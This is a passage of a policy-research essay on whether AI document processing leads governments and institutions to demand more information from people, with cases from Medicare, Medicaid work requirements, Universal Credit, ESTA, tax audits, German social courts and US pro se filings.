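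CMS said the limit of two records would speed up audits while keeping the burden on plans and providers manageable. If software had made each extra page almost no work to check, CMS would have had little reason of its own to accept fewer records. Perhaps it gave real weight to respondents' time, or perhaps its coders' time was still scarce.

### How an audit reaches a small practice

CMS sends its request for records to the plan, but a doctor's practice or a hospital often holds them, so the plan passes the request on. A practice that works with five plans could receive requests from all five. The plan has to answer to CMS, and the practice depends on the plan for patients, so the practice is in much the same position as a small supplier that receives a questionnaire from a large customer.

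The audits themselves should rarely affect any one practice. Even a sample of 110,000 members would include only about one in 290 of those enrolled in Medicare Advantage in 2023. A practice with 300 Medicare Advantage patients could expect about one of them to be sampled for each year that CMS audits, although audits for several years may arrive close together because of the backlog.

Plans' attempts to protect themselves could create more work for medical practices. Ropes & Gray advises plans to speed up their internal audits, including audits of doctors who share financial risk with them, and to fix problems such as missing signatures before CMS asks. It also expects plans to press for contracts that make these doctors repay money lost through errors in their records. A practice under such a contract has a reason to check all its notes, not just those of the one sampled patient.

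This extra checking would not appear in a count of CMS's requests, but it would still be a cost of the audits to respondents, and it could easily exceed the cost of sending the sampled records.

### Applying the four tests to Medicare

| Test | WISeR | Medicare Advantage audits |
|---|---|---|
| Processing capacity rose | Probably, after a poor start | Planned, through software and many more coders |
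| Information requests rose | Yes, clinics must send records for far more cases | Planned for many more plans and members, with fewer records per diagnosis |
| Capacity caused the rise | Partly | Partly, but staff and a rule change also contributed |
| Total respondent cost rose | Very probably, though nobody has counted the hours | Probably, mainly for plans |

WISeR is the stronger evidence that requests rose, because clinics in six states now send records that clinics elsewhere mostly keep on file. It is harder to tell whether AI caused the increase. CMS consulted private plans that used AI software and learned that it had greatly shortened their decision times. CMS also cited an estimate that AI could automate 50% to 75% of the manual work in prior authorization. The pilot was clearly intended in part to make review faster and cheaper.

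But private insurers required prior authorization long before they had this software, and CMS had already introduced it for a few services in traditional Medicare. To expand it further, CMS had to waive legal limits, and it chose to pay companies in a way that rewards refusals. Yaver points out that the government announced WISeR within days of celebrating private insurers' pledge to cut back on prior authorization. Insurers had access to the same technology, so the technology alone can't explain why traditional Medicare started requiring more prior authorization.

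A fair reading of the evidence has to consider the timing, because a pilot on this scale might have been too slow or expensive with human reviewers.

 

The fourth test would be the easiest to settle. CMS already requires the companies to report how many requests they refuse and how many clinics resubmit, and it measures clinics' experience with the process. If the agency published those figures and timed a sample of clinics preparing requests, it could produce the burden-hour estimate that the law didn't require.

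## AI and information requests in other agencies

WISeR lets researchers compare six states with the rest of the country. For most other agencies that use AI, the evidence consists of official notices, contracts and news reports. These are good sources on what people must supply and which software will read it, but they seldom explain why the agency asks for it. The order of events helps a little in judging whether the software influenced the request. If an agency already had the software when it decided to ask for more information, the software may have encouraged that decision. Software adopted after a legislature required the information is more likely to be a way of handling the added work.

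### Medicaid's work requirement

A US law of July 2025 makes Medicaid coverage depend on work for many adults aged 19 to 64, mainly those who qualify through the programme's expansion to adults with incomes up to 133% of the federal poverty level. They can comply by working, volunteering or joining a work programme for 80 hours a month, by studying at least half-time, or by combining these activities. Earning $580 a month, the equivalent of 80 hours at the federal minimum wage, also counts. CMS's *Medicaid Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals Interim Final Rule* (2026) lists who is exempt, including parents of children under 14, carers of disabled people and anyone who is "medically frail".

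States must apply the rule from 1 January 2027, and a few started earlier. States check people when they apply and at each renewal, which for most of this group will now come every six months instead of once a year. If a state can't confirm that someone complies or is exempt, it sends a notice, and the person has 30 days to prove it. Anyone who loses coverage may reapply at any time.

In November 2026 the government offered states an optional grace period for Medicaid work requirements. *Trump administration delays enforcement of Medicaid work requirements for six months* (Landi, 2026) reports that participating states won't deny or end coverage for noncompliance through 30 June 2027. States have until 11 December to decide, and about a dozen have said they will use the extra time, according to ABC News' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements* (2026). Iowa, which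 was due to start on 1 December, declined.

States in the grace period still have to check whether people comply, so the paperwork can begin before the penalty takes effect. This could produce useful evidence, because a state could count how many eligible people fail to answer a notice while letting them keep their coverage.

### How much work the rule creates

About 18.5 million adults could have to prove that they work or do something equivalent, according to Governing's *Medicaid Work Requirements Are Becoming an IT Challenge for States* (2026). The official burden estimate, in CMS's *Medicaid Program Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals* (2026), starts from 20 million and assumes that states can settle 56% of renewals using data they can already access. The other 8.8 million people would each spend two hours on the task twice a year, or 35.2 million hours. New applicants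 would add 7.5 million hours, for a total of 42.7 million.

CMS took the 56% from renewals in 2025, when states did not need to know how many hours anyone had volunteered or studied. State officials are somewhat more hopeful. For *An Early Look at Policy Decisions as States Get Ready*, Tolbert, Diana and colleagues (2026) surveyed the affected states and held focus groups with officials from eight of them. Those officials thought states could use data to settle 60% to 80% of current enrollees' cases. The work at renewal would fall to 16 million hours if states settled 80% this way, and rise to 48 million if they settled only 40%.

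The two hours are also an average. A cashier with one employer may only need to photograph a payslip, while someone who cleans for five households and volunteers at a food bank has to collect proof from six places.

CMS's rule is meant to limit these requests. Before asking a person for anything, a state must search all the reliable data available to it for every way that person might comply or be exempt. Suppose a woman earns $380 a month and takes one three-credit college course. The state may divide her pay by the minimum wage of $7.25, which gives 52 hours. Each credit counts as three hours of study a week, so the course adds 39 hours a month and brings her total to 91. A state with both wage and course data could work this out without contacting her, but a state with only the wage data would have to write to her.

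Better data costs money, however. *Assessing the Medicaid Work Requirement Vendor Landscape*, from CBPP, a think tank that expects the policy to make people lose coverage, puts the most expensive commercial income report at about $15. A newer nonprofit tool, which lets people share their payroll data by logging in to their accounts, costs about $3 per successful check. In the survey by Tolbert and colleagues, 27 states named continuing costs as an obstacle to adding data sources, and 29 said they had too little time.

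CMS values an enrollee's time at $12.92 an hour, so two hours of paperwork cost her about $26. A $15 report that spares her the work is worth buying if the state counts her time in full. But if AI can read her payslip for a few cents, a state that considers only its own budget would rather ask her for the payslip than buy the report. The rule stops states from ignoring reliable data they already have, but it doesn't make them connect to a new source where that wouldn't be effective. Cheap AI document reading could weaken the case for data matching, even though AI also makes matching easier.

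### Where AI reads the documents

Six states told Tolbert and colleagues that they planned to use AI for the work rules: Arkansas, California, Maryland, Missouri, New Mexico and Oklahoma. Another 21 had not decided. Five of the six intended to use it to process documents and improve data matching. Two planned to have it search medical claims for codes that suggest someone is too ill to work, which could spare sick people having to prove it.

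New Mexico expects a large number of uploaded documents. Its health agency will use AI to help verify payslips, volunteers' timesheets and class schedules, but caseworkers will make the decisions, according to Source New Mexico's *New Mexico one of handful of states using AI*. Liss (2026) reports in *How Shaq’s Company Piggybacked Onto a $16M Medicaid Contract* that Missouri officials are relying on a company called SteadyIQ. Its main product uses AI to sort income data from payroll, gig-work and bank accounts that people agree to link. This replaces some documents, but people must still log in and approve the report.

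New Hampshire's contract is the clearest evidence of AI that reads uploaded documents, though the state was not among the six. In March 2026, the New Hampshire Department of Information Technology (2026) asked for another $12.5 million for Deloitte, the consulting firm that maintains the state's benefits system. The work includes "AI Document Upload & OCR" and an AI chatbot, along with changes for the work rules and many other items.

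The request gives the new federal law as its main reason. It says renewals every six months will mean more cases, so automating them is "critical for workload management". At least in this document, the extra demands led to the automation rather than resulting from it.

Another part of the same contract could cause information requests to rebound, though. For food stamps, the state is buying a system that automatically checks employment and income and contacts the client when the figures disagree. Previously, a caseworker had to notice the discrepancy before a letter was sent.

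AI could also help the people who send documents. The Oklahoma Health Care Authority tells members that it takes 35 business days, or seven weeks, to process verification documents. Some products CBPP describes immediately alert users if a photo is blurry or shows the wrong kind of document. If Oklahoma's members could learn of such problems the day they upload a document, they would have time to send another before a deadline.

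### Taking a sick person's word for it

Under the federal rule, a person is medically frail only if a diagnosed condition significantly impairs their ability to comply with the work requirement. For the first year, states may take a person's word for this. Arkansas, Idaho, Indiana, New Hampshire, North Carolina and Ohio will ask for documents immediately, according to ABC News' *As work requirements kick in for Medicaid* (2026).

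A state may find the proof for a long-time Medicaid enrollee in the past 12 months of medical claims, but a new applicant has no such claims. Jennifer Tolbert, who led the survey, points out that someone may be too ill to work but unable to afford a doctor, and so may apply for Medicaid to see one. If the state requires a doctor's note, that applicant needs the insurance to get the note.

Supporters of the stricter policy don't trust people's own statements. Jonathan Ingram of the Foundation for Government Accountability, a conservative group that lobbies states on the issue, calls accepting those statements "fraud-by-design". A false statement is perjury, but prosecutions are rare, so the threat may not deter many people. Whether the documents are worth requiring depends on how many people would lie and how many sick people can't get a note.

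AI doesn't seem to explain which states chose to be strict. Only Arkansas is on both the list of strict states and the survey's list of AI users, and an overlap of about one state would be expected by chance. New Hampshire's contract suggests the survey missed some AI, so the comparison is rough. Party politics is a better guide, since Republicans have led the push for documents.

The standard of proof will rise in 2028 whatever software a state has by then, which will narrow the gap between strict and lenient states. From 2028 every state must generally require documents to prove work, study or volunteering when its data is inconclusive and the person can reasonably get them. States may then accept a person's word on illness only once per enrolment, after which they must see documents at least every 12 months.

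Indiana and New Hampshire will also check compliance every quarter, as their legislatures require. If the same people had to send proof each time, their work would double. People whose data can be matched may notice no difference.

### What happened in Arkansas

Arkansas tried a similar Medicaid work rule in 2018. Most people it covered had to show 80 hours of activity a month. Anyone without an exemption or a data match had to report every month, at first only through a website. People who missed three months lost coverage for the rest of the year. More than 18,000 people lost coverage this way before a federal court stopped the programme in 2019. Hoodline's *Sooner State Bets on Bots to Police Medicaid Work Rules* (2026) gives the same figure.

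Benjamin Sommers and colleagues studied the effects in *Medicaid Work Requirements — Results from the First Year in Arkansas* (2019). They surveyed about 6,000 low-income adults by telephone in Arkansas and three comparison states, and compared changes between 2016 and late 2018. Among Arkansans aged 30 to 49, the group the rule covered first, the share without insurance rose from 10.5% to 14.5%. Employment didn't rise significantly.

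More than 95% of the people the policy targeted appeared to meet the requirement already or to qualify for an exemption, and a third had heard nothing about it. Most of the harm therefore seems to have come from learning and compliance costs rather than from people refusing to work. A telephone survey can miss people and relies on self-reported hours, but the 95% figure would have to be very wrong to change that conclusion.

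In Arkansas, a monthly report on an ordinary website was enough to cause the losses, without AI reading anyone's documents. The new federal rule is milder in important ways, because it requires states to search their data first and most states will check only every six months. But software that reads payslips still can't help people who don't know they have to send them.

The 2025 law also extended the work requirement for food stamps, and participation in the programme fell by 14% between June 2025 and August 2026, faster than officially forecast. In Arizona it fell by about half, which officials there blamed on their difficulties in applying the new rules. Some people who left may no longer have been eligible, so these figures don't show how many lost benefits because of paperwork.

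### Congress first, software second

In Medicaid, the political decision to impose work requirements came before the AI tools. The federal government approved work requirements for 13 states between 2017 and 2021, before today's language models existed, although only Arkansas and Georgia started theirs. After the president signed the new law on 4 July 2025, Kentucky began changing its computer system within days, according to KFF Health News' *States Pay Deloitte, Others Millions To Comply With Trump Law*. Deloitte (2025) announced AI tools for the work rules on 7 August. Healthcare Dive reports that ten companies later agreed to offer states products for the rules at little or no cost.

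The law doesn't seem to have depended on AI. Legislators might have hesitated if they had expected caseworkers to read every timesheet by hand, but only six states had firm plans for AI in early 2026, while 14 planned to expand their staff's capacity. Congress also bears little of the burden, since enrollees have to supply the information and states have to process it. AI may matter more to whether the rules last, because a state overwhelmed by uploads would have a strong reason to ask Congress for relief.

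### Bank statements for Universal Credit

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes, and people with more than £16,000 in savings can't receive it. In 2022 the Department for Work and Pensions announced that it would review more than two million existing claims over five years. The department asks each claimant under review to upload several months of bank statements, often with proof of identity or rent, and an official then goes through them with her. A claimant who doesn't respond can lose her payments.

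The department planned to use 2,000 staff for this work. Two million reviews over five years would be 200 a year per person, or roughly one every working day, which people can manage without AI. The reviews began as a political decision to spend money on staff, after losses to fraud and error had risen sharply during the pandemic.

Software has a clearer role in choosing whom to question. The department has used machine learning to flag suspicious requests for advances, which are early payments to new claimants. Its accounts for 2022–23 describe trials of similar models for undeclared savings, self-employment, partners and housing costs. In December 2024 the *Guardian* reported that an internal assessment had found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality in whom the advances model recommended for investigation.

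A good selection model could reduce the burden on honest claimants if the number of reviews stayed fixed, because fewer of them would have to send statements unnecessarily. This reduction could disappear if a higher success rate led ministers to fund more reviews.

The Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025 adds a source of information. It lets the department require banks to look for accounts that receive certain benefits, including Universal Credit, and show signs that the holder may not qualify, such as savings above the limit. Banks must not pass on details of what people spend.

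Data from banks seems more likely to add requests than to replace them, at least at first. Suppose a claimant has £17,000 in her account because she is holding her mother's savings. The bank reports the account, and the department has to ask her to explain the money. Robodebt also began with a discrepancy that someone had to explain, although there the software could raise a debt if the person didn't reply.

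If no bank reports a claimant, the check proves fairly little about her. It doesn't show her earnings or whether she lives with a partner, and it can't replace a bank statement because it doesn't include her transactions. The department could still use the lack of a report to leave people out of reviews when their savings were the only concern. The Act lets the department get the data but doesn't require it to ask claimants for less information in return.

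### Social media histories from visitors

Citizens of about 40 mostly wealthy countries can visit the United States without a visa if they first get an online authorization called ESTA. The form has included an optional question about social media since 2016. In December 2025, US Customs and Border Protection proposed requiring applicants to list their social media accounts from the past five years. It also planned to ask for phone numbers from the past five years, e-mail addresses from the past ten years, and the names, birth dates and contact details of close relatives.

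Few people keep a list of their old e-mail addresses, and some would have to call relatives for other details. If the new questions took ten minutes, every million applicants would spend about 167,000 hours on them. This estimate excludes time spent deleting posts and the worry that an official might dislike an old joke.

Demand for this information predates the current software. US visa applicants have had to list their social media accounts since 2019. In 2021 OMB, which reviews federal forms, rejected a plan to extend the requirement to ESTA and other forms because the government had not shown that the answers would be useful. The 2025 proposal followed an executive order on stricter vetting of foreigners, so a change of president explains the timing better than a change in technology.

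AI could still determine how useful the answers are. An account name takes seconds to type but may lead officials to thousands of posts. Spending an hour on each applicant's posts would occupy around 600 full-time staff for a year if there were a million applicants, while software could read all the posts. Counting the items on the form would then badly understate how much the government examines.

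Some evidence suggests that the government uses AI for similar work. Axios reported in March 2025 that the State Department was using it to review the social media accounts of student visa holders. Those people already had visas, so the report doesn't establish that software would screen visitors' ESTA answers.

### Choosing which taxpayers to question

Tax authorities were scoring returns by computer decades before language models, and they don't always use the newest tools to target small taxpayers. In September 2023 the IRS announced that it had used AI to help select 75 of the largest US partnerships for audit. Their assets averaged more than $10 billion.

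GAO found that the IRS audit rate for individual returns fell from 0.9% for 2010 to 0.25% for 2019, mainly because the agency had fewer staff. The rate fell even though the agency's computers, data and selection of cases improved over the same period. This fits the small model if the cost of using a return includes the auditor's work after the return is selected.

How an agency selects people for audit can shift the burden from some people to others. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2023), Hadi Elzayn and colleagues estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although the agency doesn't record race. Much of the gap came from audits by mail of people who claimed the tax credit for low-paid workers. In the researchers' simulations, choosing returns by the total amount of underreported tax reduced the disparity.

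In Britain, HMRC has used a data-matching system called Connect since about 2010 to compare tax returns with records from sources such as banks and property registers. From 2022 it opened many more enquiries into small companies' claims for research and development tax relief and asked the firms to explain their projects in detail. But HMRC had also assigned more staff to this work, and its estimates of error and fraud in the scheme had risen, so the increase may not be a result of data matching.

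Some tax advisers suspected that HMRC was using AI to write the letters. In 2025 a tribunal ordered HMRC to say whether its research and development team used AI, after an adviser had asked for the information. Officials can send poor template letters without AI, so the suspicion doesn't prove that HMRC used it. Legislation caused a much larger increase in what HMRC asks of small businesses by requiring quarterly updates under Making Tax Digital.

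### The four cases compared

| Case | What is new | People affected | Documented AI | What came first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicaid work rules | Proof of activity or exemption, usually twice a year | About 18.5 to 20 million, of whom CMS expects 8.8 million to send proof at renewal | Reading uploads, matching data and searching medical claims in some states | Federal law |
| Universal Credit | Bank statements in reviews, and checks by banks | More than 2 million planned reviews | Models that flag advances, with trials for other risks | Government decision to fund reviews |
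| Visitors to the US | Social media and contact histories, as proposed in 2025 | Most visitors who travel without a visa | Reported for student visa holders | Executive order |
| Tax | More enquiries into UK research claims; fewer US audits of individuals in the 2010s | Mainly small companies in the UK case | Selection of large partnerships in the US | Staffing and concern about fraud |

In all four cases where requests grew or were due to grow, a political or budget decision came before any documented use of AI. This counts against the simplest version of the rebound argument, in which the software comes first. It is weaker evidence on whether politicians demanded more because they assumed that someone's software could handle the extra requests.

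Medicaid is the best place to look for that effect on a smaller scale. More than 40 states will apply the same federal law, and they will adopt AI at different times. Each state can still choose to check more often, ask for more months of proof, or use another data source instead of asking another question. If states that get document-reading software go on to tighten these rules more than states that don't, the added capacity to process documents will be a likely cause. A researcher would have to control for which party governs each state and record the rules before the software arrives.

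## What institutions do when applicants use AI

Longer requests would matter less if AI also did the extra work of answering them. In the small model, an institution asks for even more when respondents use AI tools, but the burden on respondents is still lower than it would be without the tools. This result assumes that the institution keeps processing everything people send. An office that can't keep up with AI-written applications may instead charge a fee, close its website or require people to come in person, which would restore some of the burden AI removed.

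### How much of the work AI can do

Help with forms can make a large difference. In a US experiment that Eric Bettinger and colleagues published in 2012, staff at a tax preparation company filled in much of the federal student aid form from the family's tax return, then helped with the rest. Of the high-school seniors whose families got this help, 36% went on to complete two years of college, compared with 28% of those whose families didn't. Information alone about student aid had no such effect.

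Amy Finkelstein and Matthew Notowidigdo (2019) ran a trial with about 30,000 older people in Pennsylvania who probably qualified for food stamps but didn't receive them. Within nine months, 6% of those who weren't contacted had enrolled, compared with 11% of those sent a letter about the programme and 18% of those also offered help applying.

People provided the help in both trials. Similar trials of AI are scarce, and the research on benefits applicants mostly concerns what they expect from it. Jo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens*, interviewed ten people whom the food stamp programme had rejected at least once. Each read a sample rejection letter and tried a chatbot that answered questions using the official policy manual. Participants expected to feel less watched using the chatbot than dealing with a caseworker. But the researchers identified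 new burdens and warned that applicants might trust the chatbot too much. Nine of the ten had a degree, so they were probably better than most applicants at spotting a wrong answer.

Filling in the form is often the smaller part of applying. Suppose renewing a benefit takes two hours: half an hour for the form and the rest for finding payslips and getting a letter from a landlord. If AI cuts the form to five minutes, the claimant saves 25 minutes. She loses all of that if the office asks for one more document that takes half an hour to get. An AI agent with access to her e-mail could find some of the documents, but it can't make the landlord reply. She also has to check the AI's answers, because she signs the form.

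Some evidence on small firms comes from bookkeeping. Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie (2025) found that accountants who used generative AI handled 55% more clients a week and that client firms' monthly accounts were ready about a week sooner. The accountants who chose to use AI may have been more efficient anyway. The accounts also became about 12% more detailed, which makes it easier for a tax authority or a bank to ask for more detail.

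The benefits may also be uneven. In a trial with 640 small businesses in Kenya, Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave some owners an AI adviser based on GPT-4, now an old model. The adviser had no effect on average, but owners who were already doing well gained about 15%, while struggling owners did about 8% worse. The trial tested business advice, not paperwork, but a struggling owner may have similar trouble judging whether an AI's tax answer is right.

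### Eighty-four surges in demand

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, by Chris Schmitz, Lewis Hammond and Alan Chan, provides the broadest evidence on how governments respond. It uses "agentic flooding" to mean an AI-caused surge in the number or complexity of requests that strains a service.

To find examples, the researchers asked a language model with web search which services might be affected in 12 countries and 13 areas of government. It suggested 2,288. The model then gathered evidence on most of these, a model reviewed that evidence sceptically in a separate call, and a human decided which cases qualified. Each case needed a plausible way for AI to make requests easier, a matching change in demand, and an official or a reputable outside source who attributed the change to AI. Only 84 cases, from 11 jurisdictions, met all three conditions.

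In 87% of the cases, the surge came from legally sophisticated text that was easy to produce. People generally still submitted it by hand. Requests became longer or more complex in 90% of cases and more numerous in 60%. Courts and legal services accounted for 19 cases and benefits for nine.

Governments responded in 56% of the cases, often with something minor, such as guidance on using AI. The table shows the more substantial kinds of response, which can overlap.

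| Response | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adding friction | 14 (17%) | Japan blocked submissions to a public consultation from certain internet addresses |
| Redesigning the service | 13 (15%) | South Korea added a way to check whether case numbers in court filings are genuine |
| Using AI tools | 21 (25%) | Brazil improved its detection of fake medical certificates in disability claims |

The Brazilian example shows how applicants' use of AI can lead institutions to ask more of them. If anyone can generate a convincing medical certificate, an office has good reason to want stronger proof, such as confirmation directly from the doctor. Honest patients then have to get that confirmation too.

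Schmitz and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't show how common these surges are or how much of any surge AI caused. Only 25 cases have figures over time, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT existed. Officials blamed AI in 69% of the cases, and only outside sources did in the rest. Schmitz and colleagues argue that so many different sources are unlikely to have made the same mistake independently. But officials read the same news as everyone else, and they may find it more comfortable to blame a backlog on AI than on a shortage of staff.

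### German social courts

Germany's social courts review decisions about benefits such as income support and wheelchairs. Claimants rarely pay anything and don't need a lawyer. Ordinary cases rose by 10% in 2025 and applications for urgent rulings by 47%, according to a judges' journal quoted in Walsroder Zeitung's *Sozialgerichte* (2026). Judges in several cities have noticed more AI-written submissions, and applications often run to 20 pages or more. In Saxony, some complaints reach 300 pages, according to Die Sachsen News' *Bericht* (2026).

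Judges have to read what applicants submit with AI's help carefully, even though some of it is irrelevant or invented, as the judges' association NRV (2026) points out. Applicants turn to AI partly because lawyers are hard to find. Germany has about 1,600 specialist lawyers in social law, compared with more than 11,000 in employment law, according to a Bundestag paper.

No one counts AI-written submissions, so the evidence that AI caused the surge in cases is indirect. Sozialgerichtsbarkeit Hessen (2026) reports that cases in that state rose by almost 20% in 2025 after years of decline. In Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026), the court's president writes that many signs point to AI as a main reason for a jump in urgent cases late that year. The Duisburg court was still coping, since its average case took 13.65 months, down from 14.8 the year before.

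Stricter decisions could also explain part of the increase. Sell (2026), in *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut*, reports that urgent cases against jobcentres, which pay basic income support, rose by 125% in the first seven months of 2026 compared with a year earlier. The claimants' groups that published the figure say jobcentres have become much harsher. Both explanations could be right, since harsh decisions give people a reason to go to court and AI makes it easier to do so.

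If AI mainly encouraged hopeless cases, claimants should win less often. In Saxony, their success rate in cases decided by a court fell slightly, from 23.35% in 2024 to 21.22% in 2025, according to Medienservice Sachsen, but it had already fallen from 26.34% in 2022. In 2025, about a third of completed lawsuits against jobcentres across Germany led to at least a partial correction.

In an interview with Rath (2026), *Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht*, the president of the Federal Social Court warned that urgent cases could block the system. In November 2026 the justice ministers of the German states called for measures against AI-generated urgent applications, possibly including a "protective fee", according to the newspaper taz. *Justizministerkonferenz 2026* (Schebitz, 2026) explains that the ministers can't impose a fee themselves, but that the federal justice ministry often follows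 their proposals. A fee would be a marked change from an earlier resolution, in which the ministers' conference (Justizministerkonferenz) wanted the social courts to remain free of charge as part of the welfare state and of effective access to justice.

A fee would deter people with good cases as well as bad ones. Before going to court, people can object to a decision at the jobcentre, and 51% of successful objections in 2025 were due to the office's errors or omissions. If court cases are similar, a fee would make many people pay to have an official mistake corrected. Refunding the fee to those who win would help, but they would still need the money up front.

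### Freedom-of-information fees in Australia

In September 2025 the Australian government proposed bringing back application fees for freedom-of-information requests, which it had abolished in 2010. It cited a wave of AI-generated requests. Opposition politicians called the changes undemocratic.

A flat fee makes sense as a deterrent to people who use AI to send hundreds of short requests, because they would pay for each one. It does little to deter a single request that AI has made very long. Requests for one's own personal records would stay free under the proposal, so the fee would mostly affect people trying to find out how an office works. A welfare group investigating another system like Robodebt might have to pay for each request, and such a group often needs several to learn which documents exist.

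### Self-represented litigants in US federal courts

American federal courts provide better data than most of the 84 cases. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) analyses more than 4.5 million civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. For nearly two decades, about 11% involved someone without a lawyer, but the share reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. The number of such cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490, while the number with lawyers hardly changed.

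Several details are consistent with AI causing the increase. It came almost entirely from people bringing cases, not people being sued. It was concentrated in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where much of the work is writing a clear complaint, and barely appeared in specialised areas such as patents. It was spread across nearly the whole country. The researchers ran detection software on a sample of 1,600 complaints and found AI-generated text in 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026.

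Cases took no longer to finish, but they involved more activity. By mid-2025, a case without a lawyer had about 23 docket entries, such as motions and orders, in its first six months, compared with 17 before AI. Together with the rise in cases, this increased total entries per court by 158%. Some of that work falls on the people and firms being sued, who have to answer the extra motions.

Shah and Levy don't claim to have shown that AI caused the increase. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* offers other explanations. Filings began rising in 2021, before ChatGPT, and household debt was growing. In 2025 the federal government cut back its enforcement of consumer and civil rights law, which may have left more people to sue for themselves. The response also questions the detection software, which can wrongly flag the writing of people whose first language isn't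 English.

The debt explanation is the weaker of the two, because people who fall behind on debts mostly get sued, and the number of defendants without lawyers fell slightly. The retreat from enforcement fits the data better, particularly the large jump in 2025. The detection results also leave room for causes other than AI. If 18% of the 41,490 cases in 2025 contained AI-generated text, that would be about 7,500 cases, well short of the increase of 18,280 over the old average. However, the software can miss edited AI text, and some people may have used AI for advice and then written the complaint themselves.

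*The New Pro Se* (2026) finds a similar rise, from 11.33% to 16.94% of plaintiffs, but no clear evidence that people were replacing lawyers with AI. Because it covers the same courts, it is better evidence of the rise than of its cause.

More people are getting into court, but Levy told MLex (*AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*) that it is still "very, very, very rare" for someone without a lawyer to win. In *Artificial Access to Justice*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) found that courts were more likely to dismiss complaints that software had flagged as AI-written. AI may be better at producing something that looks like a complaint than at supplying the facts a judge needs. It may also lead more people with weak cases to file, which would lower the success rate even if AI improved each complaint.

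The surge happened even though filing a federal case costs $405 unless the court waives the fee. In Germany, a small charge may likewise not stop people who believe they are owed thousands, but it could stop someone who is disputing €80 and has no savings.

### Cover letters

Employers faced the same problem when AI made it easy to write a good cover letter. A letter tailored to a job used to take effort, so it suggested that the applicant was serious and could write. Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert (2025) studied applications on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs. They found that employers were willing to pay noticeably more for workers whose applications closely matched the job before language models arrived, but not afterwards.

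Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which written applications carry no information about ability. Employers in the simulation hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often than in the market before AI, and the least able fifth 14% more often. This is the extreme case, so the real effect has probably been smaller so far.

Jingyi Cui, Gabriel Dias and Justin Ye (2025) studied an online job platform that gave some workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. Workers with the tool wrote letters that matched the job more closely, and they heard back from employers more often. But the link between a well-matched letter and a reply weakened by 51%, and employers paid more attention to workers' past jobs on the platform. Relying more on work history roughly follows the recommendation from Qian and Yu's model of AI-equipped applicants, but it disadvantages newcomers with no record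 yet.

An earlier experiment with nearly half a million jobseekers was more encouraging. Emma Wiles and colleagues gave some of them software that improved the writing in their résumés. Employers hired this group 8% more often than the others and were no less satisfied with their work. Clearer writing may have helped employers see what these people could do. The software mainly corrected and clarified what people had written, whereas a language model can write the whole letter.

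Some employers have also returned to in-person interviews. In 2025 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company would include at least one round of them. How many employers have added interviews or tests because of AI is unclear, since many already used them. Where employers do add in-person interviews, an applicant who saves an hour by using AI to write a cover letter may spend half a day travelling to the interview.

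### Who loses when friction returns

Suppose an application takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. The office receives too many applications and starts requiring a two-hour visit. Someone with AI now spends three hours, still less than before. Someone without it spends seven, so other people's use of AI has made her worse off. For a person who lives far from the office or uses a wheelchair, the visit might take six hours, so she would spend seven hours even with AI, two more than she originally spent without it.

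Fees also burden people on low incomes more than organisations. Germany's standard monthly allowance for a single adult is €563, so a €30 fee would take about 5% of it. An organisation that files thousands of claims can treat the same fee as a business expense. The Dutch government instead stopped companies that filed objections to property valuations for owners from collecting fees on certain types of request. This targets the companies' incentive to file and leaves individual owners free to object.

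Friction may become less effective as AI improves. Software can already solve many of the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, while people with poor eyesight still struggle with them. Measures that require payment or appearing in person will probably stay effective longest, but they are also the hardest on poor and disabled people.

Governments can also respond by cutting the benefit or tightening its rules. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions bases its budgets on past take-up, so spending would exceed the plan if AI helped many more eligible people to claim. If the government then made cuts to avoid paying more, existing recipients would lose money because others had claimed what they were entitled to.

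### Whether redesign avoids the trade-off

Schmitz and colleagues think governments can avoid much of this by preparing early. If applicants have a reliable digital identity, an office can limit each person to a reasonable number of requests without charging a fee. It can also fill in what it already knows about applicants, which makes applying easier whether or not they use AI. A structured form with short fields prevents 300-page submissions and is easier for software to process. More than 100 jurisdictions already have some digital identity system, though quality varies a lot.

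The German judges' association suggests a similar online route for the social courts, one that is simple and offers help along the way. This could suit many benefit disputes, since a claimant could give the date of the decision and say what she thinks is wrong with it instead of having to write a legal brief.

This approach has limits. A person without a smartphone or valid papers may find a digital identity harder to get than the benefit itself, so the office has to keep another way to apply. Short form fields also work badly for people with unusual circumstances, who most need room to explain them. A cap on requests per person doesn't reduce the load when 10,000 people each send one reasonable application.

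Evidence that redesign works is also thin. The 13 redesigns among the 84 cases were all small changes, and the study didn't measure whether any response worked. The main obstacle to redesign is probably timing. A court or agency that already takes payments can introduce a fee quickly if the law allows it, while a new identity system can take years. Schmitz and colleagues therefore expect that governments may often fall back on friction, because it is the only response they can put in place quickly enough once a surge arrives.

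## Programmes in which data processing reduced what people supply

Some institutions fill in what they know about people, and a few ask for nothing at all. In May 2026, US states renewed public health coverage for about 2.7 million people without sending them a form. Cases like this are the best evidence that an institution with more data can ask people for less, although most rely on ordinary data matching rather than recent AI.

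### Renewing Medicaid from existing records

States have to check, usually once a year, that people on Medicaid still qualify. They first try an *ex parte* renewal, in which the state's software checks the person's file and sources such as payroll databases and food stamp records. If these show that the person still qualifies, the state renews the coverage and notifies them. If not, it sends them a form, and they can lose coverage if they don't return it.

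*Periodic renewal of Medicaid eligibility* (2015), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires states to check available records first and renew coverage "without requiring information from the individual" whenever reliable information allows. The rule was still in force in August 2026. However, a related rule reproduced by FindLaw generally bars states from ending someone's coverage because of a data match without first asking that person about it.

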